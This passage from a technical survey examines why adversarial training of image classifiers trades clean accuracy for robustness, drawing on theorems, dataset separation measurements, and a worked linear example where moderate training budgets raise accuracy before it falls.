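Tsipras and colleagues also prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier with a budget of at least $2\eta$ sets the weight of every weak feature to zero. Clean accuracy is then 95%, and the classifier withstands any attack with a budget below 1. In this example, clean accuracy falls by about five points and then stays level as the test budget grows from 0.08 to nearly 1.

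The certificate from the geometric analysis, score divided by slope, shows how far flatness explains the loss. Moving every feature by some amount changes both the average of the weak features and the reliable feature by at most that amount, so both score functions have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1. Each certificate therefore equals the size of the score, which is typically about 0.04 for the average and always 1 for the reliable feature. The robust classifier responds fully to the reliable feature and is completely flat in the other 10,000 directions.

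Accuracy falls because the classifier discards features that together contain nearly all the information about the label. The classifier is still too insensitive, since it keeps its answer when reversing the weak features changes the most probable label, but a measure of overall steepness would not detect this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the theorem as changing the criterion for acceptable features, which must still predict the label after the allowed change to the input.

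In a small experiment that fits this account, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell images of handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. Photographs and deep networks are much more complicated, and the theorem doesn't establish that photographs contain features of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues accept that some benchmarks may allow a perfectly accurate and robust classifier.

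### Separated classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that image benchmarks do allow one. Call the classes $r$-separated if any two images with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. Give each class $i$ a score equal to the image's distance from the nearest possible member of that class, divided by $r$:

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X_i).$$

The classifier predicts the class with the smallest score. For an unaltered image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A change shorter than $r$ moves each score by less than 1, so the correct class stays below 1 and the others stay above it. The classifier is therefore right on every image, with or without such a change, and its scores have a slope of at most $1/r$. Clean accuracy doesn't have to fall until the budget reaches half the class separation.

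The researchers measured this separation in four datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad groups.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smallest distance, as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
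| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled images is 54 of the 255 steps in a colour value, so their neighbourhoods overlap only beyond about 27/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is less than a third of that. In terms of the scores above, a classifier that is robust to 8/255 can have a slope of 32, and a slope of 9.4 is enough to fit every measured image, so these distances don't force the surface to be too flat.

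Two of the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 support this conclusion. In one, the researchers deliberately included the test images in robust training. The network then labelled 100% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack at 0.031. An ordinary architecture can therefore form a surface that is both accurate and robust on these images, though the experiment doesn't measure performance on new photographs.

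The other experiment used standard adversarial training. The network correctly labelled 99.8% of its training images, and about 93% of them under attack, but only 83.5% of unaltered test images, compared with 93.8% for a network trained without attacks. A decision surface too flat to follow the borders between classes would also have failed on the training images, as Béthune and colleagues' low-temperature networks did. The ten-point fall at 8/255 therefore looks like a failure to generalise to new images.

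### What measured separation leaves open

The theorem is about every image that could occur, but the table covers only images in the datasets. The paper acknowledges this and argues that close pairs with different labels must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

The paper's control experiment shows that this evidence is weak. The researchers gave CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest were 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images. Half of 0.098 is 0.049, which is more than the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), so random labels pass the separation test even though no classifier can predict them on new images. The average distance from a training image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour also barely changed, from 0.479 with real labels to 0.476 with random ones. Most of the measured separation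 reflects how far apart any two photographs are when each has thousands of values.

Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem would pass the test too. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from the version with 10,000 weak features, any two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, because at least one feature would differ by that much. Half that distance is 25 times the budget of 0.08 at which robust classifiers must lose accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* objects that the classes in this problem aren't truly separated, since Gaussian noise has no upper limit. That is correct, but measuring distances in a sample would not have revealed the overlap. So the distances between photographs can't rule out that photographs resemble this problem. The network's near-perfect fit to its training images is stronger evidence against flatness at 8/255.

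*On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* accepts that the classes are separated and argues that the obstacle is continuity. Neural networks are continuous functions, and several continuous classifiers, each accurate in its own region, can't always be joined into one continuous classifier that is accurate everywhere. The paper proves an exact condition for joining them in certain domains of complex numbers. If such a domain has holes, some boundaries can't be the zero line of any continuous function.

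This doesn't undermine the separation theorem. Its score is a distance, which is defined and continuous for every possible image, so there are no regional classifiers to join. The continuity paper also doesn't claim that real decision boundaries are generally of the problematic kind. It looks for evidence in MNIST and similar datasets, and reports that its measurement fails at the first step on CIFAR-10.

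### Overlapping classes

Once the budget exceeds half the separation, no classifier can be both correct and robust on every image. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) describes adversarial pruning, which trains a classifier on the largest $r$-separated subset of the training examples.

A small increase in the perturbation budget can sharply reduce accuracy. Suppose there are only two images, equally common, differently labelled and one unit apart. At a budget of 0.49, a classifier can label both correctly. At 0.51, the best robust classifier gives both the same label, so clean accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues more generally that a budget slightly above a suitable value can make the best robust classifier very different from the most accurate one, even if every label is certain.

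If the classes overlap, robustness and accuracy can conflict at any attack budget, but they don't always. Suppose two equally common classes form bell curves of equal width along a single feature, centred on −2 and 2. The most accurate boundary is at zero. An attacker moves both curves towards zero by ε, and by symmetry the best boundary stays at zero. Clean accuracy therefore stays the same until ε reaches 2, where the attacker can make the curves coincide and no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy.

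Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, worked out what happens with many features. For equally common classes centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with independent features of variance 1, the Bayes classifier gives feature $i$ the weight $\mu_i$. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the weights of the best robust classifier are

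$$w_i=\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\;0).$$

Every weight shrinks by ε, and features with $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$ get zero weight, as the weak features did in Tsipras and colleagues' problem. With features like these, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one only if all the useful features are equally strong, a condition Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider unrealistic. The table applies the formula to two features with $\mu=(2,1)$.

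| Budget ε | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε | Robust accuracy of the Bayes classifier at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 98.73% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.25 | (1.75, 0.75) | 98.72% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 98.66% | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 97.72% | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 0) | 97.72% | 69.1% | 58.8% |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 32.7% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes at first. It falls by a percentage point as the weaker feature drops out, then stays level and finally collapses. Between budgets of 1 and 2, the score function becomes steadily flatter, but clean accuracy doesn't change because it depends only on the direction of the weights.

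Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that the loss of clean accuracy is of order $\varepsilon^2$ for small budgets, so halving a small budget cuts the loss to about a quarter. "Small" here means small relative to the distance between the classes. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, a budget of 0.08 is enough to move the weak features of one class exactly onto those of the other, even though it looks tiny for any one feature.

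Starting from the most accurate classifier, the first gains in robustness lower accuracy very little, and none of them raise it. At the most accurate boundary, the accuracy curve is at its peak and therefore level, so moving the boundary by a small distance $t$ lowers accuracy only by order $t^2$. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, prove for single-feature inputs, under mild conditions, that sensitivity to an attacker is not at its lowest there. Some small move reduces sensitivity roughly in proportion to $t$. They define sensitivity as the fastest rate at which accuracy changes when an attacker alters a property of the data, such as the average of one class. This differs from robust accuracy within a budget, but the result has the same form.

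Flattening directly reduces accuracy when one class is more common. In that case, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues' robust classifier adds a constant to the score in favour of the common class, and this constant doesn't shrink as the weights do. If 80% of inputs are positive, and a single feature is centred on 2 for positive inputs and −2 for negative ones, clean accuracy is 98.3% at a budget of zero, 97.8% at 1, 94.6% at 1.5 and 80.0% at 1.9. As the feature's weight shrinks, the constant outweighs the feature over a wider range of inputs, until the classifier labels almost every input positive. This is the mechanism the hypothesis proposes, but accuracy doesn't rise first.

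### Ambiguous images and the Bayes-error bound

Some photographs don't contain enough information to determine the label. A small picture of an animal's back, for example, might show a cat or a dog. Even the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest error rate possible, will mislabel some of these photographs. Its error rate is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) uses the Bayes error to calculate an upper limit on robust accuracy.

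Robustness can be treated as a requirement to spread each image's label over its whole neighbourhood, which blurs the distribution of each class. Blurring can't reduce the overlap between classes, so the Bayes error stays the same or rises. On two artificial datasets with two features, blurring with a budget of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on one and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the other.

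Blurring the data can raise the error on it without lowering clean accuracy. For example, two symmetrical bell curves overlap more after blurring, but the best boundary between them stays in the same place. Clean accuracy falls only if blurring changes which class is more probable somewhere, as it did in the middle of Zhang and Sun's second dataset.

On their first dataset, an ordinary network reached 91.23% clean accuracy, just below the ceiling of 91.46% set by the Bayes classifier. Training for guaranteed robustness lowered the network's clean accuracy to 89.66% and raised its certified accuracy by about five points to 84.24%, close to the calculated limit of 85.72%.

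For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% robust accuracy at 2/255. This is hard to believe, because the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's benchmark keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, which allows every change allowed at 2/255. Measured robust accuracy can overstate true robustness, but the attacks would have to miss a harmful change on about 8% of all test images to explain the gap. The error more likely comes from Zhang and Sun's estimate of the distribution of photographs, which they build from individual images. This estimate is very unreliable because each image has 3,072 values.

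They also argue that ambiguity undermines the case from class separation, citing a relabelling project in which human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. But ambiguity makes robustness and accuracy conflict only when nearby images have different most probable labels. If an isolated image is a cat with probability 70%, no classifier, robust or not, can be right about it more than 70% of the time on average.

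The lower bound on error also depends on whether a classifier must withstand every change within the budget. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) examines a weaker standard, which requires a classifier to withstand only most of those changes. The paper's lower bound for this standard equals the bound for withstanding every change within a much smaller neighbourhood.

### How far the boundary moves

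Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on how far robustness can move a decision boundary. They consider two classes and classifiers of any shape. Let $A_0$ be the region that the Bayes classifier labels positive, and $A_\varepsilon$ the corresponding region for a classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy at budget ε. The distance $d_H$ between the regions is the farthest that any point of one lies from the other, within a bounded part of the input space. For budgets up to 1 in the ℓ2 norm,

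$$d_H(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\;\le\;\begin{cases}C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\\[2pt] C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

Similar limits hold for other norms, with a suitably adapted definition of smoothness.

The corners matter because robust error includes correctly classified points within ε of the boundary. For small ε, this error is roughly the clean error plus ε times the length of the boundary, with more weight on stretches where images are common. The best robust classifier therefore shortens its boundary where this loses little accuracy. Rounding off a corner at a scale $t$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $t$, which lowers robust error by order $\varepsilon t$. It also mislabels a region with area proportional to $t^2$, where the probabilities of the two classes differ by an amount proportional to $t$, which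 adds error of order $t^3$. These effects balance when $t$ is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A smooth boundary such as a circle moves inwards by a distance proportional to ε. Robustness flattens the boundary here, in the sense of reducing sharp bends.

Morris and colleagues call this distance "geometric accuracy", but it isn't the share of images labelled correctly. The number of labels that change depends on how many images lie between the old boundary and the new one. If the classes are separated, the boundary can move far through the empty space between them without changing any image's label. Morris and colleagues instead assume that images occur everywhere, including on the boundary. They also assume that one class becomes steadily more probable than the other with distance from the boundary. Images close to it are then almost equally likely to belong to either class, so mislabelling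 them lowers accuracy only slightly. Moving the boundary by a distance $D$ lowers clean accuracy by at most order $D^2$, which gives a loss of order $\varepsilon^2$ for smooth boundaries and at most order $\varepsilon$ for boundaries with corners. The $\varepsilon^2$ loss agrees with Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues' result for Gaussian classes.

For photographs, the guarantee is weak because its constants depend on the number of input values. In the smooth case, $C_1$ is proportional to that number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and 3,072 × 8/255 is about 96, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The limit is informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ for inputs with $d$ values. When $d$ is 3,072, that bound hardly shrinks as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller.

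Morris and colleagues also prove a version for a finite number of training examples. Even its less demanding form, which allows corners, requires at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that number has nearly 7,000 digits at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

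## Theory with limited data: how robustness could raise accuracy first

With unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, ordinary training already reaches the Bayes classifier, so robustness can't improve clean accuracy. With few examples there is room for improvement, because the classifier learns chance patterns along with real ones. Suppose nine of the ten cat photographs in a small training set happen to have a dark top-left corner. A classifier can lower its training loss by using that corner, but it will make mistakes on new photographs. With thousands of values per photograph and only a few hundred photographs, some such coincidences are bound to occur.

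Most patterns that appear in training data by chance are weaker than the real ones. A penalty on sensitivity applies to every pattern the classifier uses, but a moderate penalty can eliminate weak chance patterns while leaving strong real ones in use. Statisticians call this the balance between bias and variance. Variance is the error that comes from the chance features of one training set, and bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many training sets. A heavier penalty usually lowers variance and raises bias, so accuracy on new data is often best at some intermediate penalty.

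### A worked example

The example below is an invented illustration, simple enough to calculate by hand, and does not come from a published experiment. Two equally common classes have labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input has 1,000 values:

$$x = y\mu + z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Ten entries of $\mu$ equal 0.5 and the other 990 are zero, so ten values carry information about the label and the rest are noise. There are 100 training examples. The classifier predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$, its weights have length at most 1, and its loss is the linear function $-y\langle w,x\rangle$.

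Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can move every value by up to ε. The most damaging choice moves each value in the direction that hurts the classifier, which costs it $\varepsilon|w_j|$ for value $j$. Averaging over the training set turns adversarial training into

$$\max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\ \sum_j\left(\hat\mu_j w_j-\varepsilon|w_j|\right),\qquad \hat\mu_j=\frac1{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}y_i x_{ij}.$$

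Here $\hat\mu_j$ is the estimated mean of value $j$. A weight with the same sign as $\hat\mu_j$ contributes $|w_j|(|\hat\mu_j|-\varepsilon)$ to the sum. If $|\hat\mu_j|\le\varepsilon$, that contribution can't be positive, so the best weight is zero. For the remaining values, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives weights proportional to $|\hat\mu_j|-\varepsilon$. The solution is therefore

$$w_j\ \propto\ \operatorname{sign}(\hat\mu_j)\,\max(|\hat\mu_j|-\varepsilon,\,0).$$

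Adversarial training shrinks every estimated mean towards zero by ε. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues' robust classifier has the same form but uses the true means instead of estimates.

Each estimate averages 100 values with a standard deviation of 1, so its own standard deviation is 0.1. The ten useful estimates scatter around 0.5 and the 990 useless ones around zero. A budget of 0.25 lies 2.5 standard deviations from the mean of each group, so it removes nearly all the useless weights and almost none of the useful ones.

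Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give the clean accuracy for Gaussian classes like these as $\Phi(\langle\mu,w\rangle/\|w\|_2)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The calculation for three budgets follows.

- **ε = 0.** The weights are proportional to $\hat\mu$. The numerator is about 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The squared length is about 2.5 from the signal plus 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 from estimation error. The ratio is 2.5/√12.5 = 0.71, which gives 76%.
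- **ε = 0.25.** The useful weights now average 0.25, so the numerator is about 1.25. The squared length is about 0.75, of which the useless values contribute only 0.02. The ratio is 1.44, which gives 93%.
- **ε = 0.5.** Half the useful estimates fall below the budget and drop out. The numerator is about 0.20, the length is about 0.22, and the ratio is 0.89, which gives 81%.

The table adds more budgets and two measures of robustness. The first is robust accuracy at a fixed test budget of 0.1. The second, in the last column, is the average ℓ∞ distance from an input to the decision boundary.

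| Training budget ε | Useful weights left (of 10) | Useless weights left (of 990) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Average distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 76% | 5% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 314 | 87% | 49% | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 45 | 92% | 84% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 12 | 93% | 87% | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 92% | 87% | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0 | 89% | 84% | 0.54 |
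| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 81% | 76% | 0.61 |

These figures use the expected value of each sum, so results for a single training set would differ by a point or more, especially in the last row, where few weights are nonzero. Once the budget exceeds every estimated mean, all the weights are zero and accuracy is 50%. This typically happens at a budget of about 0.65, and by 0.8 it has happened for 99% of training sets.

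Clean accuracy plotted against stability follows the curve that the rise-then-fall hypothesis describes. It climbs by 17 points and then falls to chance, while the distance to the boundary grows throughout. Robust accuracy has its own peak at a training budget near 0.3.

With unlimited data, the rise in accuracy disappears. Each estimate equals its true mean, so the ten useful weights are all $0.5-\varepsilon$ before rescaling and the others are zero. Increasing ε shrinks the ten weights equally, which changes no prediction. Accuracy stays at 94% for every ε below 0.5 and then drops to chance.

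### What causes the fall in the example

Accuracy starts to fall before many useful weights have disappeared. At ε = 0.4, about eight of the ten remain, but they are very uneven, whereas the ideal weights are equal. For example, estimates of 0.45 and 0.6 are fairly close to equal, but subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.05 and 0.2, so one value now counts four times as much as the other. At larger budgets, the classifier stops responding to more of the useful values.

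The weight vector has a length of exactly 1 until all the weights become zero, so the slope of the score function in the ℓ2 norm stays constant until then. In the ℓ∞ norm, the slope is the sum of the absolute weights, which falls from about 24 at ε = 0 to about 1.8 at ε = 0.5. Whether the surface flattens therefore depends on the norm. Flattening it along the 990 useless directions raises accuracy, but flattening it along the ten useful ones lowers it.

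The example favours a rise because its signal is concentrated in a few strong values. If the same total signal is spread evenly over all 1,000 values, each mean is 0.05. Ordinary training still reaches 76%, and the ceiling with unlimited data is still 94%. But the true means are now smaller than the errors in estimating them, so shrinking the estimates can't remove the errors without also removing signal. Accuracy falls without rising first, to about 74% at ε = 0.05 and 71% at 0.1. This version resembles Tsipras and colleagues' problem, in which thousands of weak features together carried most of the information.

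Any method that removed the useless weights would also have produced the rise in the first version, whether or not it involved attacks. Statisticians have long used the same kind of shrinkage, called the lasso, on data with no adversary.

### Logistic and hinge losses

Few people train classifiers with a linear loss, which keeps falling as a margin widens, even if the margin is already large. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's theory covers the logistic loss and the hinge loss, which is zero for an example once its margin reaches 1. In their model, the number of examples $n$ and the number of input values $d$ both grow while the ratio $n/d$ stays fixed.

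The outcome depends on whether the training set is robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under every allowed attack. For separable data, increasing an ℓ∞ budget lowers clean accuracy. Increasing an ℓ2 budget doesn't affect it, because training converges to the direction with the widest margin, and an ℓ2 attack reduces every margin by the same amount for a given weight length, so the best direction stays the same.

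A training set that is separable at ε = 0 can stop being separable as ε grows, because larger budgets make separation harder. The rise and fall described earlier for non-separable data can then begin. This fits a curve that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plot for ℓ∞ training, in which clean accuracy falls, then rises, then falls again. The peak in the middle of such a curve supports the hypothesis only if accuracy there is higher than with ordinary training.

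Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) concurrently derived similar formulas in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* and checked them in simulations with 200 input values and the hinge loss. With very few examples per input value, the training budget did not affect clean accuracy. With more data, small ℓ∞ budgets improved it. With much more data, the gain vanished and larger budgets reduced accuracy.

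In this model, the benefit is greatest with intermediate amounts of data. It disappears when examples are extremely scarce, whereas in the worked example scarcity increases it. The unlimited-data theory would lead us to expect the loss with plentiful data, because Taheri and colleagues gave the input values unequal strengths.

Taheri and colleagues also found that the training budget that gives the best robust accuracy was typically larger than the budget used in testing, and that it got smaller as data increased. Likewise, in the worked example, the best training budget for withstanding attacks of 0.1 is about 0.3.

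### A critical strength for adversarial training

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, asked how strong an attack must be before adversarial training behaves differently from ordinary training. They began with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a label, and with ℓ2 attacks. The critical strength is of order

$$\varepsilon^*\sim\sqrt{d/n}.$$

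This is also the size of the error in the fitted model. Each of the $d$ coefficients is off by roughly $1/\sqrt n$, so the combined error has length about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Far below the critical strength, adversarial and ordinary training follow nearly the same path, and the differences between them are negligible compared with the model's random error.

Far above the critical strength, the result depends on how much data there is. If $n$ is much larger than $d$, the two methods give statistically different models. If $d$ is comparable to $n$ or larger, the adversarially trained model's coefficients shrink to zero, so it predicts zero for every input. Training has produced a completely flat predictor, as with Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's linear classifiers. In the worked example, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 3.2, and an ℓ2 budget of about 3.5, the length of the estimated mean, would reduce all the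 weights to zero.

Neural networks have no formula of this kind, so Xing and colleagues proposed a substitute. They define ε\* as the largest budget at which the loss on attacked training images is no higher than an ordinary network's loss on unaltered test images. The idea is that, up to this budget, the attack raises the loss no more than switching from training images to new ones does for an ordinary network.

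An ordinary 18-layer ResNet had a test loss of 0.184 on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training loss was 0.180 at a budget of 0.5/255 and 0.215 at 1/255, so ε\* is about 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual budget of 8/255. Under the ℓ2 norm, the estimate of ε\* was 24.8/255, or about 0.1, which is a fifth of the usual 0.5.

| Dataset | Training images | Estimated ε\* (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.5/255 |
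| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 3.3/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1.0/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 4.0/255 |
| SVHN | 50,000 | 4.9/255 |
| MNIST (wider network) | 50,000 | 48/255 |
| MNIST (narrower network) | 50,000 | 26.1/255 |

In networks, ε\* falls as the training set grows, but much faster than the linear theory predicts. Under the theory, five times as much data should divide ε\* by √5, or about 2.2. On CIFAR-10, it fell by a factor of 6.6.

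Xing and colleagues list test accuracies of 94.1%, 89.8%, 87.2% and 81.0% for training budgets of 0, 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255. All but the first are accuracies under attack, so they don't show whether clean accuracy rises to a peak. The network trained at 0.5/255 has a clean accuracy of at least 89.8%, which could be above or below the 94.1% at a budget of zero.

Training also changes at the threshold. Up to a budget of about 0.5/255, the robust network stayed in the same low-loss region of weights as the ordinary one, and a path of good networks connected the two. At larger budgets it left that region, and at much larger ones it overfitted more late in training. Xing and colleagues offer ε\* as a diagnostic, not as advice on which budget to use.

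In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) also find regimes of this kind for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how much attention to give each one. They analyse a simplified network and artificial images in which one patch contains the signal and the others contain noise. With small attack budgets, adversarial training closely follows ordinary training. With moderate budgets, the attack cancels the difference between signal and noise in the attention mechanism. The mechanism therefore keeps weighting all patches almost equally, and the transformer reduces to a linear model.

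The collapsed network has lost a way of responding to the image but can still classify well. The theory gives the same form of upper bound on clean error in both regimes, although the linear model needs a stronger signal and longer training. An upper bound alone can't determine whether clean accuracy rises or falls between the regimes. Once the budget reaches the strength of the signal, no classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

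### When robust training fits a more complicated function

The argument that accuracy rises at first assumes that robust training produces simpler classifiers. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem where robust training produces more complicated ones. The task is to predict a number from a single input. Most inputs are whole numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), and the correct output equals the input. A few inputs lie slightly to either side of a whole number and have that whole number as their correct output. The true function is therefore a staircase, flat around each whole number and rising in between.

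With 40 training examples, ordinary training fits a nearly straight line. The line is slightly wrong on the rare inputs beside each step but good everywhere else, including at whole numbers missing from the training set. Robust training requires the same output throughout each neighbourhood, so it fits a staircase. With few examples, it extends the staircase badly where it has no data, so its test error is higher. The gap closes as data increase, and with enough examples robust training does better because it has learned the correct flat steps.

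The gap arises because flattening a function near the data can make it steeper elsewhere. If the function has to stay flat for a quarter of a unit on each side of every whole number, it has only half a unit left to climb one unit, so its slope there must double. A conflict between accuracy and robustness doesn't explain the gap, since the best possible predictor in this problem has both, and neither does a failure of optimisation, since the training problem is convex.

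Raghunathan and colleagues then changed the true function to a horizontal line, which made robust predictors simple as well. Robust training now had the lower error at every sample size they tried, because requiring the same output for nearby inputs averages out noise in the training labels. Without label noise, the advantage disappeared. Robustness can therefore help or hurt in almost the same problem, depending on whether the correct function is still simple when it has flat regions.

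They found both patterns in images. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the clean error, and it helped most when there were few training examples. On CIFAR-10, at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, it raised the clean error, though by less as the training set grew. Like the staircase, CIFAR-10 seems to be a case where a robust model needs extra data to match the accuracy of a standard one, whereas the worked example predicts the largest gains when data are scarce.

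### When more data makes a robust classifier worse

If the budget is too large, extra data can lower clean accuracy. In the worked example, at ε = 0.55, just above the true mean of the useful values, training on 100 examples gives an accuracy of roughly 75%. With unlimited data, no estimate exceeds 0.5, so every weight is zero and accuracy is 50%. The small training set does better only because a few of its estimates for useful values exceed 0.55 by luck, and those values keep nonzero weights.

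Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study a closely related model. They also use Gaussian classes, a linear loss and an ℓ∞ budget, but limit each weight separately instead of limiting the total length of the weight vector. They report that under a weak adversary, more data always lowers the loss on unaltered test inputs. Under a strong adversary, with a budget at least as large as the class means, more data eventually raises that loss. Under an adversary of intermediate strength, the loss falls, rises and falls again as the amount of data grows.

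A direct calculation doesn't reproduce the middle regime for their stated problem. With their loss and weight limit, the best weight for an input value is the positive limit if the estimated mean exceeds ε, the negative limit if it is below −ε, and zero otherwise. When the true mean exceeds ε, extra data make the correct choice steadily more likely, so the loss should only fall. Their simulations with a different loss support the middle regime better. For a single input value with a class mean of 1, the share of misclassified points rose and then fell as data were added, at budgets between 0.7 and 1.0.

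Min and colleagues also give an example that concerns accuracy directly. Positive points lie at height μ above a line and negative points at height μ below it, at the same horizontal positions. The classifier's boundary is made of horizontal steps. If ε is less than 2μ, a robustly trained classifier makes no errors on unaltered points. If ε is greater, the neighbourhood of a positive training point extends past the negative point beneath it, so the boundary has to move below both and the negative point gets the wrong label. The boundary causes no errors at positions missing from the training set, but each new position added to the set creates one, so accuracy falls towards 50% as data increase.

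Both examples of harm involve budgets large enough to erase the difference between classes. Min and colleagues say that practical budgets do not usually exceed the signal. In their support vector machine experiment, however, more data raised the test loss at a budget of 0.7 even though the class means were 1, so harm can begin at budgets smaller than the signal.

### The best rates for any method

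The results so far concern particular training methods. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, instead derived how quickly the best possible method's excess error over the Bayes classifier can fall as data grow, in the worst case over a broad class of problems. They assume that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. The parameter β describes how smoothly it varies, and α describes how rare nearly ambiguous inputs are.

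Their classifier divides the input space into cells of width $h$ and fits a polynomial in each. When smoothness is the same in every direction, its excess clean error is at most of order

$$h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}+\left(nh^d\right)^{-(1+\alpha)/2}.$$

The first term, bias, grows as the cells widen because the fit blurs real detail. The second term, variance, grows as the cells narrow because each contains fewer examples. The bound is lowest at a width of order $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$. This gives a version of the rise and fall in accuracy as smoothing increases, even without an attacker.

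An attack of radius $r$ changes the best width to

$$h\ \asymp\ \max\left\{n^{-1/(2\beta+d)},\ r^{1/(\beta+1)}\right\}.$$

With one input value, β = 1 and 1,000 examples, the best width for clean accuracy is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Defending against an attack of radius 0.01 also requires a width of about 0.1, so only stronger attacks require more smoothing than is best for clean accuracy. With a million examples, the best width for clean accuracy is 0.01, and this threshold falls to a radius of 0.0001.

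Zhang, Peng and Yang then set a limit on the excess clean error and ask how robust a classifier can be within it. They prove the result for fairly rough problems, with β no greater than 1 and αβ below 1, and find three regimes:

- With a tight limit, the cost of attacks is high, and small changes to the limit do not reduce it.
- With a moderate limit, allowing more clean error steadily reduces the cost of attacks.
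- With a loose limit, the cost has reached its minimum, and allowing still more clean error brings no benefit.

In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the error under attack was nearly constant, then fell, then levelled off. The conflict between clean accuracy and robustness can be mild. In one case with an attack radius of $n^{-1/2}$, requiring the best rate for clean accuracy multiplies the excess error under attack by a factor of order $n^{1/24}$, or about 1.8 for a million examples.

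Requiring robustness does not improve clean accuracy at any point on this trade-off curve, because the baseline methods already smooth by the right amount.

### Where a peak should appear

The worked example gives specific predictions for the size and position of the peak. The table shows the same calculation for other training sets, still with ten useful values, each with a mean of 0.5.

| Input values | Training examples | Clean accuracy at ε = 0 | Highest clean accuracy | Budget at the peak |
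|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 76.0% | 92.6% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 94.2% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 59.8% | 91.4% | 0.3 |

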